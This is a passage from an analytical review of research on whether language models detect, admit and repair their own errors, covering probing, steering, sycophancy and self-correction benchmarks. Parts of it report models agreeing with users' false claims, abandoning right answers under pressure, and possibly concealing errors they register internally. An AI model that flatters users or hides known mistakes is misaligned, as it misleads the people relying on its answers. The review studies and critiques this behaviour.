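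Half of the Wikidata answers were right, so a model that retracted at random would have a precision of about 0.5, and these retractions did well above that. The Celebrity figures for Qwen and Olmo are less impressive because those sets contained 1,000 wrong answers each and only 142 and 209 right ones, respectively. Random retraction would give Olmo a precision of 0.83, and its actual precision of 0.88 is based on only 17 retractions.

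The answers to the verification questions show that the model has the knowledge it needs to detect the error, but not that it would detect it. A model that replies "Chicago" has only stated a fact about Clinton. The researchers' procedure compared Chicago with New York City and found the conflict.

### Silence or a failure to detect

Yang and Jia considered two explanations for the missing retractions. The model might detect the error as it writes but not admit it, or it might treat the wrong answer as correct at that moment, regardless of how it would judge the answer if asked separately.

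To decide between them, the researchers needed to measure how the model assessed its answer just after giving it, regardless of whether it later retracted the answer. They trained probes on 2,400 questions from three other datasets, half of them paired with wrong answers written by GPT-4-turbo. They call the probe's output the model's "belief". It measures how closely the activations resemble those that normally follow a right answer, and the term does not imply conscious conviction.

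In all three models, belief scores predicted retraction better than they predicted correctness, and the wrong answers that a model kept had scores similar to those of right answers. These results favour the explanation that the models misjudged their answers, in which case scores should be low mainly for the answers they go on to retract. If the models had noticed their errors without admitting them, scores should have been low for wrong answers in general, including those never retracted.

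A failure to transfer to new data would also explain why the probe predicted correctness poorly, but not why it predicted retraction well.

Low belief is also different from uncertainty. For Llama on Wikidata, the average spread of the token probabilities in an answer predicted retraction with an AUROC of 0.518, barely better than guessing. Low self-consistency, measured as disagreement among five sampled answers, did little better, at 0.533.

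Yang and Jia trained another probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, and it told them apart with 81.9% accuracy. This complicates the claim that the model does not know it is wrong. Information about correctness was available, but the model did not seem to turn it into the state that leads to retraction. However, many of the right answers in the test sets came from an answer key, while the wrong ones came from the model, so a probe trained on similar data could partly be detecting which answers the model would have produced itself.

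The belief scores resemble the signal that Kumaran and colleagues found just after Gemma's answers. That signal matched the model's later verdict on an answer more closely than it matched whether the answer was correct.

### Steering the belief

Yang and Jia then used steering to test whether belief affects retraction. They took the average activations after right answers in the outside datasets, subtracted the average after wrong answers, and used the difference as a "belief direction". They added or subtracted this direction at the last token of the model's answer, then let the model continue writing without further steering.

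Pushing towards "this is wrong" made every model retract more than 70% of its answers on both sets of questions, while pushing towards "this is right" reduced retraction almost to zero. The effect held with different wordings of the question and with randomly sampled continuations.

The 70% covers right answers as well as wrong ones, and the difference matters. When a test set contains equal numbers of each, as Llama's Wikidata set did, the published recall and precision are enough to work out the false-alarm rate:

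F = H × (1 − precision) / precision

This gives the following values, which include the fine-tuned version of the model discussed below.

| Llama 3.1 8B on Wikidata | Wrong answers retracted (H) | Right answers retracted (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25.8% | 2.8% | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| Steered towards "wrong" | 92.7% | 87.0% | 0.33 | −1.29 |
| Fine-tuned | 84.5% | 23.6% | 1.73 | −0.15 |

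Steering turned the model's strong tendency to keep its answers into an equally strong tendency to retract them, and made it much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is to be expected, because the researchers steered every answer in the same direction. Making every answer look more wrong to the model has the same effect on these figures as lowering its threshold for retraction.

The experiment therefore shows that the belief direction influences retraction. It does not show whether the direction represents a judgment that the answer is wrong or a readiness to take answers back. The first seems more likely, because the direction was built from outside data that contained no retractions. Yang and Jia also built a direction from answers the model had retracted, but it worked less well. It raised recall to 73% on Wikidata, and about 57% of the resulting retractions took an awkward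 form, such as naming the person's friend or teammate instead.

If the belief account is right, the model in the Clinton example does not detect its error while writing. It can state the relevant facts when asked, but it does not use them to judge its answer as it writes. What looks like a failure to admit an error can therefore be a failure to detect it at the time. The evidence is also consistent with a simpler account, in which a single error signal must be stronger to produce a retraction than to affect the answer to a direct question.

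### From belief to retraction

Yang and Jia found that a model's belief about its answer affects retraction in two ways. First, it affects whether the model keeps writing after the answer. Llama stopped immediately after 74% of its Wikidata answers, which left it no opportunity to retract them. Steering it towards believing the answer was wrong cut that share to 0.2%, and the model then typically mentioned the person's birthplace or profession, which could expose the error. Steering it towards believing the answer was right raised the share to 99%.

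Adding the word "is" after the answer ("Hillary Clinton is") also kept Llama writing, without steering. This raised recall on Wikidata from 26% to 57%, although the false-alarm rate also rose, from about 3% to 12%. Much of Llama's failure to retract on these questions therefore came from stopping too soon. On Celebrity, however, the added word made no difference. Early stopping also cannot explain why the other two models retracted less than Llama, since Qwen stopped straight after the answer on only 0.3% of Wikidata questions and Olmo on 6%.

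The second route runs through the attention heads. Attention weights determine how much a head draws from each position, and value vectors carry the content it receives. Steering towards "wrong" slightly increased the weight on the answer. To find out which mattered, Yang and Jia copied the weights and the value vectors separately from a steered run into an unsteered run, with "is" added in both runs. Copying the weights barely changed Llama's recall on Wikidata (57% to 59%), but copying the value vectors raised it to 98%.

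How much a model can write also matters when a user challenges its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would correct a wrong answer after a challenge. When replies were cut short, the probe also weakly predicted whether the model would abandon a right answer (AUROC 0.57 to 0.69). This suggests that short replies partly reflect a general readiness to change answers. When models had room to reason, adding the probe's score to their initial confidence did not improve predictions of whether they would abandon a right answer. These changes are not retractions, because the user prompted them.

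### What fine-tuning changed

Yang and Jia next fine-tuned the models on examples in which each answer was followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". Llama's recall rose from 26% to 85% on Wikidata and from 15% to 90% on Celebrity. On Wikidata, recall rose from 11% to 79% for Qwen and from 13% to 85% for Olmo.

The original belief direction still controlled retraction in the fine-tuned models. Pushing Llama towards "wrong" made it retract every wrong answer and nearly every right one. When pushed towards "right", it retracted only 28% of its wrong answers on Wikidata. The original probes also tracked correctness better after fine-tuning. Yang and Jia conclude that training improved retraction mainly by making the model's beliefs more accurate.

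The figures for Llama on Wikidata support only part of that conclusion. Sensitivity improved from 1.26 to 1.73, but the criterion moved much further. With only the criterion changed, the model would have retracted about 78% of its wrong answers, compared with about 34% with only the sensitivity changed. Most of the gain in recall therefore came from rejecting answers more readily, and the share of right answers rejected rose from 3% to 24%. Training also taught the model to give a verdict after every answer, so it could no longer skip the check by ending its response.

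The Celebrity results fit the explanation better, since d' rose from about 0.7 to 2.6, a large gain in sensitivity. But the training and test questions were of the same kind, and the model may have learned cues that distinguish answers taken from the key from its own wrong answers. A test on unrelated questions would be needed to show that the model had become better at judging its answers in general. The same question about what training changes arises when developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for disclosing failures.

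### Larger models, reasoning and other tasks

The three main models were small, and their retraction rates would be a poor guide to those of larger models. Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53% of its wrong Wikidata answers, about twice the rate of the 8B version, with similar precision (0.91). Belief scores still predicted retraction better than correctness, but less strongly than in the smaller models. Yang and Jia suggest that a simple probe may find it harder to separate the many features a large model represents together.

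Retraction also depends heavily on how the question is phrased. Llama 8B retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the question began "Can you name", but only 6% when it ended "Just name one". The second wording probably encourages the model to stop after giving a name. The model had the same stored knowledge in both cases, so neither figure measures a fixed tendency to admit errors.

The evidence beyond factual questions is thin. Yang and Jia collected 188 maths problems that Llama 8B had got wrong and had GPT-4.1 mark where each solution first went wrong. Steering Llama towards "wrong" around that point produced a correct final answer in 38% of cases. But steering it towards "right" also did so in 18%, so some of the improvement probably came simply from disturbing the calculation. The method also relied on GPT-4.1 to locate the error.

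Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which write at length before answering and often interrupt themselves with remarks such as "Wait, no". These models have more opportunities to check their work, so a test based on what follows a short answer provides little information about them.

Some evidence suggests that models can carry signs of error through a long solution without expressing them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's worked solution to a maths problem would be wrong. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, yet the model's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Yuan, Su and colleagues conclude that models detect their reasoning errors and conceal them, which is close to the explanation that Yang and Jia rejected.

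That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. This probe, like the one trained on Llama's own answers, was trained on correctness labels, so its success need not mean that the model treats its work as wrong. It also reached 0.79 from the first step of the solution alone, before any error had appeared in the text. At that point it can only be predicting that the solution will fail, perhaps because the problem looks hard.

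To rule out problem difficulty as the explanation, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts had higher error scores in all four non-reasoning models they compared, though only slightly in one. The study's one reasoning model was a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.85 overall, but within problems the right attempts had higher error scores, and the difference was not significant. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts, too few to draw a conclusion.

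Longer reasoning does not guarantee admission either. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the written reasoning of R1 models. On a set of school maths problems, the models gave the right final answer but left the planted error uncorrected in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. This looks like correction without admission, but the models could also have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch without noticing the error.

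### False claims made by users

A similar gap appears when the error is someone else's. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages on false statements taken from exam questions. Some prompts asked outright whether the statement was true. In others, the statement was incidental to another request, such as a student asking for search terms for revision or a professor asking for papers on the topic.

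The models generally challenged incidental false statements less often. They pushed back in some way in 65.3% of replies to the students and professors, but usually fewer than half of those replies said explicitly that the statement was wrong. The rest only hedged, for instance by calling it an oversimplification. In 29.4% of all replies to these requests, the model mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the approval first. Models also challenged a claim less often when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend.

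A direct question forces the model to check the claim, much as the verification questions did for Llama, but a request for search terms does not. A model that doesn't push back may therefore never have assessed the claim, or may have assessed it and deferred to the user, and replies alone cannot show which. Starting each reply with "Wait a minute" increased pushback and, for some models in English, raised it to the level seen with direct questions. Like the "is" added to Llama's answers, this may prompt a check that the model would otherwise skip. It also made some models challenge true statements more often, so part of the effect was probably a lower threshold for objecting.

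The wording of a model's pushback affects how readers judge false statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* had 300 participants rate false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction, and even then fewer than half of the final ratings were that the statement was inaccurate. Among Chinese speakers, ratings changed significantly only after replies that combined approval with indirect pushback. A test that records only whether a model pushed back would miss these differences. Yang and Jia's generous standard for retraction has the same weakness, since it counts a conflicting birthplace as an admission.

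*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines models' internals to test whether they fail to detect a user's false belief or detect it and agree anyway. Across twelve open models, many of the attention heads that responded most to false statements in isolation also responded most to false claims by users. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway, which is the opposite of what Yang and Jia found about models' own answers.

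The two findings may not conflict. The heads help a model resist false claims, but Pandey identified them from averages over prompts with false claims, whether or not the model then agreed. The heads' signal could have been weak in the cases where Gemma agreed, just as Llama's belief that it had made an error was weak when it failed to retract. Agreeing with a user may also involve deference, which need not play a part when a model does not retract its own mistake.

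## Admissions that do not track real errors

A model that defers to users may agree with their false claims and may also disown its own correct answers. Such cases bear on whether admission and detection are separate abilities. Models that fail to retract errors they can recognise may be examples of detection without admission. A double dissociation also requires the reverse, a model that admits an error without having detected one.

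A model's admissions don't track real errors if it concedes about as often when it is right as when it is wrong. One wrongly withdrawn answer isn't enough to show this, because a model that really checks its work from noisy evidence will still withdraw a right answer now and then. A model that concedes everything also admits all its mistakes, so admissions of real errors alone don't show that it can detect them.

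### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's battery can reveal this pattern. Its 524 items cover learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention, executive function and "prospective regulation" (choosing how to tackle a question before answering it). In one item, the model must say which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100. In another, it is told that all 30 students passed and must say whether "Some students passed" is technically true or false. After answering, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether to bet that it is correct. Cacioli adapted these choices from a 1996 study by Koriat and Goldsmith, in which people decided which of their answers to volunteer.

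The main measure is the withdraw delta, the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. A delta near zero means withdrawals are unrelated to correctness, whether the model withdraws almost none of its answers or almost all of them.

Cacioli described three profiles among the 20 models. Four Gemini models from Google and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 80B showed blanket confidence, keeping at least 95% of their answers. Only DeepSeek R1 showed blanket withdrawal, keeping 10% or fewer. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, showed selective sensitivity, with an average delta of at least 15 points. The other six did not consistently fit any profile.

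Some of the deltas rest on very few errors. Sonnet's delta was 93 points on the 88 executive-function items, but it answered 97.7% of them correctly, so it made only two errors. The figures imply that it withdrew both, along with about 7% of its right answers. If Cacioli's average weights five sets of items equally, leaving out this one would reduce Sonnet's average delta from 39.4 points to about 26.

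Accuracy and withdraw delta were almost unrelated across models, with a correlation of 0.16. Cacioli described the two rankings as largely inverted, which would suggest that more accurate models are worse at monitoring themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits that description, ranking 13th for accuracy and second for delta, but an inverse relationship across models would have produced a negative correlation.

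### Withdrawing nearly everything

DeepSeek R1 looks like the clearest case of admission without detection, since it withdrew nearly all its answers although almost all of them were right. An early analysis also described its withdrawals as inverted, with R1 withdrawing right answers and keeping wrong ones, but the corrected version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) traced that result to a recording error. R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions, and the software had logged each refusal as a wrong answer that R1 kept and bet on.

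The free-text grading was also unreliable for other models. Of the 168 answers it marked wrong, at least 73 were right. A model that stood by one of those answers would have seemed unwilling to admit a mistake. The corrected analysis therefore uses only the 452 items with two fixed options.

On those items R1 made six errors and withdrew all six. It also withdrew 422 of its 446 right answers, so only about one in 70 withdrawals was of a real error. This makes its withdrawals useless for filtering out mistakes, but it doesn't show that R1 cannot detect them. A model that withdrew 94.6% of its answers at random would withdraw all six errors about 72% of the time, and a model with good sensitivity and a very low threshold might also withdraw all six. With the usual correction for extreme rates, R1's sensitivity (d') is about −0.1 and its bias (c) is about −1.5. R1 clearly leans strongly towards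 withdrawing answers, but six errors are too few to estimate its sensitivity.

R1's withdrawals also probably don't mean "this answer is wrong". On 37% of its right answers, R1 withdrew the answer and also bet that it was correct. The next highest rate was 17%, for the small model Gemma 3 1B. R1 may have been treating withdrawal as a cautious option. The bets aren't a better measure of error detection, since R1 bet that five of its six errors were correct but made the same bet on only 39% of its right answers.

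The opposite profile, blanket confidence, also looks less uniform in the corrected analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 errors, and its withdrawals were essentially uncorrelated with correctness (0.002). The Qwen reasoning model kept 26 of its 27 errors. Cacioli classified neither as having proven blanket confidence, because the standard requires at least 35 errors, even for a model that keeps all of them. Gemini 3 Flash showed no measurable relationship between withdrawal and correctness. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro did show one, although the battery had grouped them with the models that keep everything.

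These classifications are unstable. When Cacioli repeatedly drew half of each model's items at random, only six of the 20 classifications reproduced reliably. He also settled several of the rules after seeing the data, and he presents the results as descriptions of these models, not as a validation of the method.

### Judging afterwards and regulating beforehand

The battery also compared models' withdrawal of answers they had given with their choice, before answering, to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. Some models seemed good at one and not the other, as the comparison of Sonnet and Gemma 27B suggested, but the correlation of 0.17 across all 20 models was too uncertain to show that the two are independent. The misgrading of the free-text answers does not affect this correlation, because it depends on what the models chose to do, not on whether their free-text answers were right.

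A correlation near zero could reflect two separate abilities or two poor measurements of one ability. With 20 models, a study has only a 62% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.3. Cacioli also gave each item to each model only once, so chance variation in the answers adds noise to both measures and tends to pull the correlation towards zero. The two halves of the battery correlated at only 0.51. The direction of the relationship is also uncertain, since the models' rank correlation was −0.14.

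### Giving up an answer under pressure

R1 withdrew its answers when offered a neutral choice. In conversation, concessions more often follow a user's objection. By 2023, Sharma and colleagues were studying sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A model that says "you're right, I made a mistake" may have rechecked its answer and found an error, or it may just be giving in to the user.

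*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models change their answers when another source disagrees. The main model tested was Gemma 3 12B, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it an answer attributed to another language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could control whether it agreed with Gemma. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer.

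Changing an answer in response to good advice is not a failure. If a model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, probability theory gives a new confidence of:

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

This is above one half whenever p is greater than a, so the model should keep its answer if its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy. An adviser that is right 50% of the time provides no information, so its advice should not change the model's answer or confidence.

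Gemma changed its answer much more readily than that when its first answer was hidden. The last column of the table gives the confidence (calculated from token probabilities) above which Gemma kept its original choice more than half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed to keep the answer, in theory | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
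| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice raised it by almost exactly the right amount.

When Gemma could see its first answer, as it would in an ordinary conversation, opposing advice changed its choice in 39.2% of cases, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Gemma never changed a visible answer if the adviser agreed or gave no opinion. Seeing the answer raised its confidence enough to outweigh its overreaction to disagreement, so it ended up slightly more confident in its first choice than the evidence justified. On average, this experiment therefore does not show Gemma conceding too readily when it can see its answer.

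Kumaran and colleagues also did not separate these rates by whether the first answer was right, so the rates do not measure false concession. A simpler task, choosing the even number from a pair, comes closer to measuring it. Gemma always chose correctly at first, and it later abandoned 8.8% of its right answers when it could see them. When the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time. If a change counts as flagging an error, d' is about 2.0, so these changes tracked real errors fairly well. But both percentages are averages over all types of advice, and Gemma probably abandoned right answers more often under opposing advice alone. The task is also so easy that Gemma could solve it again instead of relying on any memory or signal of error.

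GPT-4o and o1-preview, both now old models, also kept an answer more often when it was visible than when it was hidden. An adviser with a stated accuracy still differs from a user who simply insists, and a model may have learned to placate users but not other models.

### Revising alone and revising in company

A model that changes its answer after an objection might have changed it anyway on a second look. To separate the effect of other opinions from that of reconsideration, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026), in *MEDLEY-BENCH*, had 35 models assess 130 problems in medicine, computer troubleshooting, code review, software architecture and statistics. Each model first gave an analysis with five claims and its confidence in each. It then revised this analysis in private, using a checklist to identify its least certain claim, the best argument against its most confident claim, and any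 contradictions. In a separate run, it revised the same analysis after seeing the views of eight other models and a summary of the majority position. The difference between the two revisions estimates the effect of other opinions.

In a check of the private stage on five models, a general request to review the analysis led them to revise 37% of their claims on average, while the checklist led them to revise 96%. Revising a claim does not always mean abandoning it, but when a model revises almost every claim on request, the revisions are little evidence that it found particular faults.

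The published scores for the two model families that Abtahi and colleagues use to illustrate their main conclusion do not support it. They conclude that larger models are better at evaluation, meaning judging the quality of reasoning, but not at control, which includes adjusting their approach and resisting unjustified pressure. If true, this would be a dissociation between recognising a problem and acting on it.

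| Model | Evaluation | Control | Social robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3N 4B | 16.7 | 9.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9 | 39.6 | 55.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.7 | 76.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.9 | 80.1 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.3 | 69.7 | 54.5 |

Control and evaluation scores rise together at every step in both families until Gemma 4, where both fall. This is unsurprising because both scores come from the same ratings by other language models, and a single factor explains 80% of the differences between models on those ratings. Abtahi and colleagues interpret this factor as general articulacy. They tried to remove it by comparing each model's abilities with its own average, and found that evaluation was the weakest ability in all 35 models. This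 may only mean that the judges marked evaluation more strictly, and it is an odd basis for their claim that models know better than they act.

The social robustness score in the last column is a better measure of unwarranted concession. It comes mostly from fixed rules that reward a model for resisting a wrong majority and for moving towards a right one. Among the GPT models, it does not improve steadily with size, which somewhat supports a weaker version of the claim. However, 100 of the 130 problems have no single right answer, so the rules rely on the majority view of 28 models, checked by three more. On those problems, a model that gives way may be making a mistake or sensibly recognising that the question is open.

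In a follow-up with 11 models on the 30 problems that have known answers, Abtahi and colleagues reversed the summary of the majority view but left the other models' arguments unchanged. The overall scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed, while Mistral Small's rose by 11.6 points, which suggests that Mistral was following the reported majority more than the arguments. The original majority was often wrong on these problems, so the reversed summary may have pointed Mistral towards the right answer, though Abtahi and colleagues call its improvement paradoxical.

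### Whether conceding everything is an ability

A program that added "I withdraw this answer" to every reply would admit every error it made. It would also withdraw every correct answer, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 100%, and it would have no sensitivity to whether an answer was wrong. R1's behaviour comes close to this. It should not be counted as skill at admitting errors, just as a patient who answers "yes" to every question on a recognition test should not be credited with a good memory.

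One objection is that all of a model's decisions to keep or withdraw answers are policies produced by training, so R1's policy should count as much as any other. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, whose figures the later correction replaced, Cacioli (2026) accepts that these decisions are policies but says the test is whether a policy's output carries information about which answers are right. This test excludes blanket withdrawal without requiring introspection. It is also easy to pass, since a model could pass by withdrawing its answers to every long or technical question without examining any of them.

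Yielding to an objection is harder to classify because it varies from case to case. Gemma yielded more often to advisers with higher stated accuracy and less often when its own confidence was high. Weighing disagreement this way is a real ability, and a useful one when the adviser is reliable, but it could lead the model to apologize for a right answer as easily as for a wrong one.

Blanket withdrawal and yielding therefore show that a model can produce the words of an admission without detecting an error, but not that it can admit its errors accurately without detecting them. If admission is to count as an ability and not just an act, the missing half of the double dissociation would need the second finding. The evidence would have to come from a model whose unprompted admissions track its real errors even though the verdicts it gives when asked directly do not.

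## Why a noticed error is often not repaired

Admitting an error takes only words, but correcting one takes a right answer. In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed nearly every wrong answer it had flagged, and only about a third of the changes were right. A repair can fail at three points after a model notices an error. The model may not start one. It may not find the fault, which in a long solution can lie many steps before the wrong result. Or it may find the fault and replace it with another mistake. The last link of the correction chain therefore breaks down further:

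P(repair | detect) = P(start | detect) × P(locate | start) × P(better answer | locate)

A model can also fix a wrong answer without detecting or locating the error, by ignoring its old solution and solving the problem again. A test of correction therefore needs to account for how often a fresh attempt would have succeeded.

### What a second attempt gains and loses

The usual test of self-correction has a model answer a question and then review its answer without outside help. Comparing accuracy before and after hides two opposite effects, because the model may fix some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured the two effects separately:

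CL = P(right after | right before)

CS = P(right after | wrong before)

CL, the "confidence level", is the share of right answers that survive the review. CS, the "critique score", is the share of wrong answers that become right. If Acc1 and Acc2 are the model's accuracy before and after the review, then:

Acc2 = Acc1 × CL + (1 − Acc1) × CS

GPT-4 Turbo, for example, got 93.6% of a set of school maths problems right at first. When it reviewed its answers, it kept 96.8% of the right ones (its CL) and fixed 23.9% of the wrong ones (its CS). Out of 1,000 problems, it would spoil about 30 of 936 right answers and fix about 15 of 64 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell to 92.1%. To break even, it would have had to fix about 47% of its errors. Llama 3 8B spoiled a larger share of its right answers, but it started with only 71.0% right and fixed 44.9% of its errors, so its accuracy rose to 78.1%. A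 review is riskier for a very accurate model because it has many right answers to spoil and few errors to fix.

Yang and colleagues tested eleven models on these problems. CL was at least 87.9% for every model, while CS ranged from 3.7% to 48.1%. A low CS doesn't show which step of repair failed because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a model may keep a wrong answer out of stubbornness or because the question is too hard for it.

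Yes-or-no questions allow a finer analysis, because changing a wrong answer always produces the right one. CS is then the hit rate and 1 − CL the false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, with three review prompts. One repeated the question, one stressed confidence in correct answers, and one encouraged the model to look for errors. Their figures give the following values.

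| Review prompt | Wrong answers changed (H) | Right answers changed (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 29.8% | 14.0% | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Stress confidence | 8.9% | 3.9% | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Look for errors | 62.3% | 45.4% | 0.43 | −0.10 |

Yang and colleagues found that any prompt that improved one of their two scores worsened the other. They describe this as a trade-off between two capabilities, but on these questions it is almost entirely a shift in how readily the model changes its answers. Llama changed seven times as many wrong answers when told to look for errors as when told to be confident, yet its ability to tell wrong answers from right ones was practically the same.

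Fine-tuning did more than prompting. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on examples of wrong answers followed by corrections, and it then changed almost every answer, including 98.7% of its right answers on BoolQ. When they mixed in examples of right answers that stayed the same, the model changed 57.8% of its wrong answers and 16.3% of its right ones. This gives a d' of 1.18, compared with 0.52 after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. However, the training and test questions came from the same task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the mixture helped the model keep right answers but not repair wrong ones.

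### Starting a repair

A model may leave an error uncorrected even when it has the knowledge to fix it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. For example, in one version the user writes, "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3." In the other, the user asks only the question, and the model must continue a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3."

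The tests used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning error, and 448 solutions to harder problems with genuine errors that a language model had made. Tsui scored whether the model arrived at the right final answer and defined a "blind spot" as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

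The blind spot is 0% if a model corrects an error equally often in the user's message and in its own reply, and 100% if it corrects the error only in the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. On the school maths problems, the models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but 18.3% when it was in their own reply. A lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the problem and the error were the same in both cases.

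Adding "Wait" after the error raised the 18.3% to 79.6% and reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% across all three sets. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models therefore had most of the ability needed to correct the error but did not start correcting it unprompted.

The experiment doesn't show why the models did not begin to correct their own errors. When a user states a wrong answer, that prompts a comment, and the model has to reply. After giving its own answer, the model can stop, as Llama did after most of its answers in the retraction experiments. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of who made the error from that of where it appears in the conversation.

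Steering experiments suggest that a repair can be triggered in more than one way. While Llama 3.1 8B processed its own error, Tsui used the average difference in activations between the two versions to shift the model's activations towards those for a user's error. The model then solved 25.8% of the school maths problems instead of 1.9%, while a shift in a random direction made no difference. "Wait" also produced large improvements, but it hardly moved the activations in the direction Tsui used, so it probably works by a different mechanism.

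Every problem in these sets contained an error, so a model could do well by restarting every solution. The results do not show whether "Wait" would also make a model abandon right answers. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, a similar phrase, "Wait a minute", led some models to challenge true statements.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy to fix, since many are in problems that the model could have solved. Tsui therefore collected errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. This change had worked well on planted errors, but the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of their natural ones. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that a model knows enough to catch, although a fresh attempt would also fix a few by chance. Failing to start a repair is therefore probably not the main reason that small models leave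 their own errors uncorrected.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five instruction-following datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", whereas the typical example in a dataset generated by reasoning models contained 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples generated by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school maths problems, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% with its own errors but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% with users' errors, so the gap narrowed partly because the model got worse at correcting users' errors.

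### Finding the fault

Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to find and fix errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback. The earlier successes reported for two self-correction methods, Reflexion and RCI, had depended on using the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, then tested whether finding mistakes or fixing them was harder for models.

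"LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location" presents a dataset of 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2. Most are wrong, and the first mistake in each, if there was one, is marked. The tasks were simple and unambiguous, such as alphabetizing words or tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the exact step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases. Prompts that made the models check every step separately also made them report more mistakes in correct solutions, which again looks like a change in the threshold for reporting a mistake.

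To test repair on its own, Tyen and colleagues cut each solution off just before the first mistaken step and had PaLM 2 write that step again, up to eight times, until it differed from the original. The model then completed the solution. For comparison, they did the same from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired from the true mistake | Wrong answers repaired from a random step |
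|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets in order | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Restarting from the true location of the mistake made repairs 1.7 to 3.5 times as frequent, but 56% to 82% of the wrong answers still stayed wrong. Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck, and that models can correct them well once they know the location. Location clearly matters, but the second claim overstates how well models correct mistakes.

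The researchers removed the faulty step and kept asking PaLM 2 for another until it gave a different one, without telling it that it had made a mistake. The model therefore did not quite know where the error was. The experiment shows that a model can repair an error without detecting or locating it, provided that someone else has done both.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) suggests that models still have trouble finding the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when they are given a reference solution.

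### Flagging and fixing in the same models

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three models and found that those that flagged more of their errors did not also fix more, which suggests that noticing an error is not the hard part of repairing it. Each model attempted 500 of the harder problems from a school maths dataset. For every wrong solution, Li asked the model in one prompt whether the solution was correct, and in another to check its work and correct any errors. In a third test, the model first named the step where it thought the error was and then used that as a hint.

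| Model | Errors | Flagged | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
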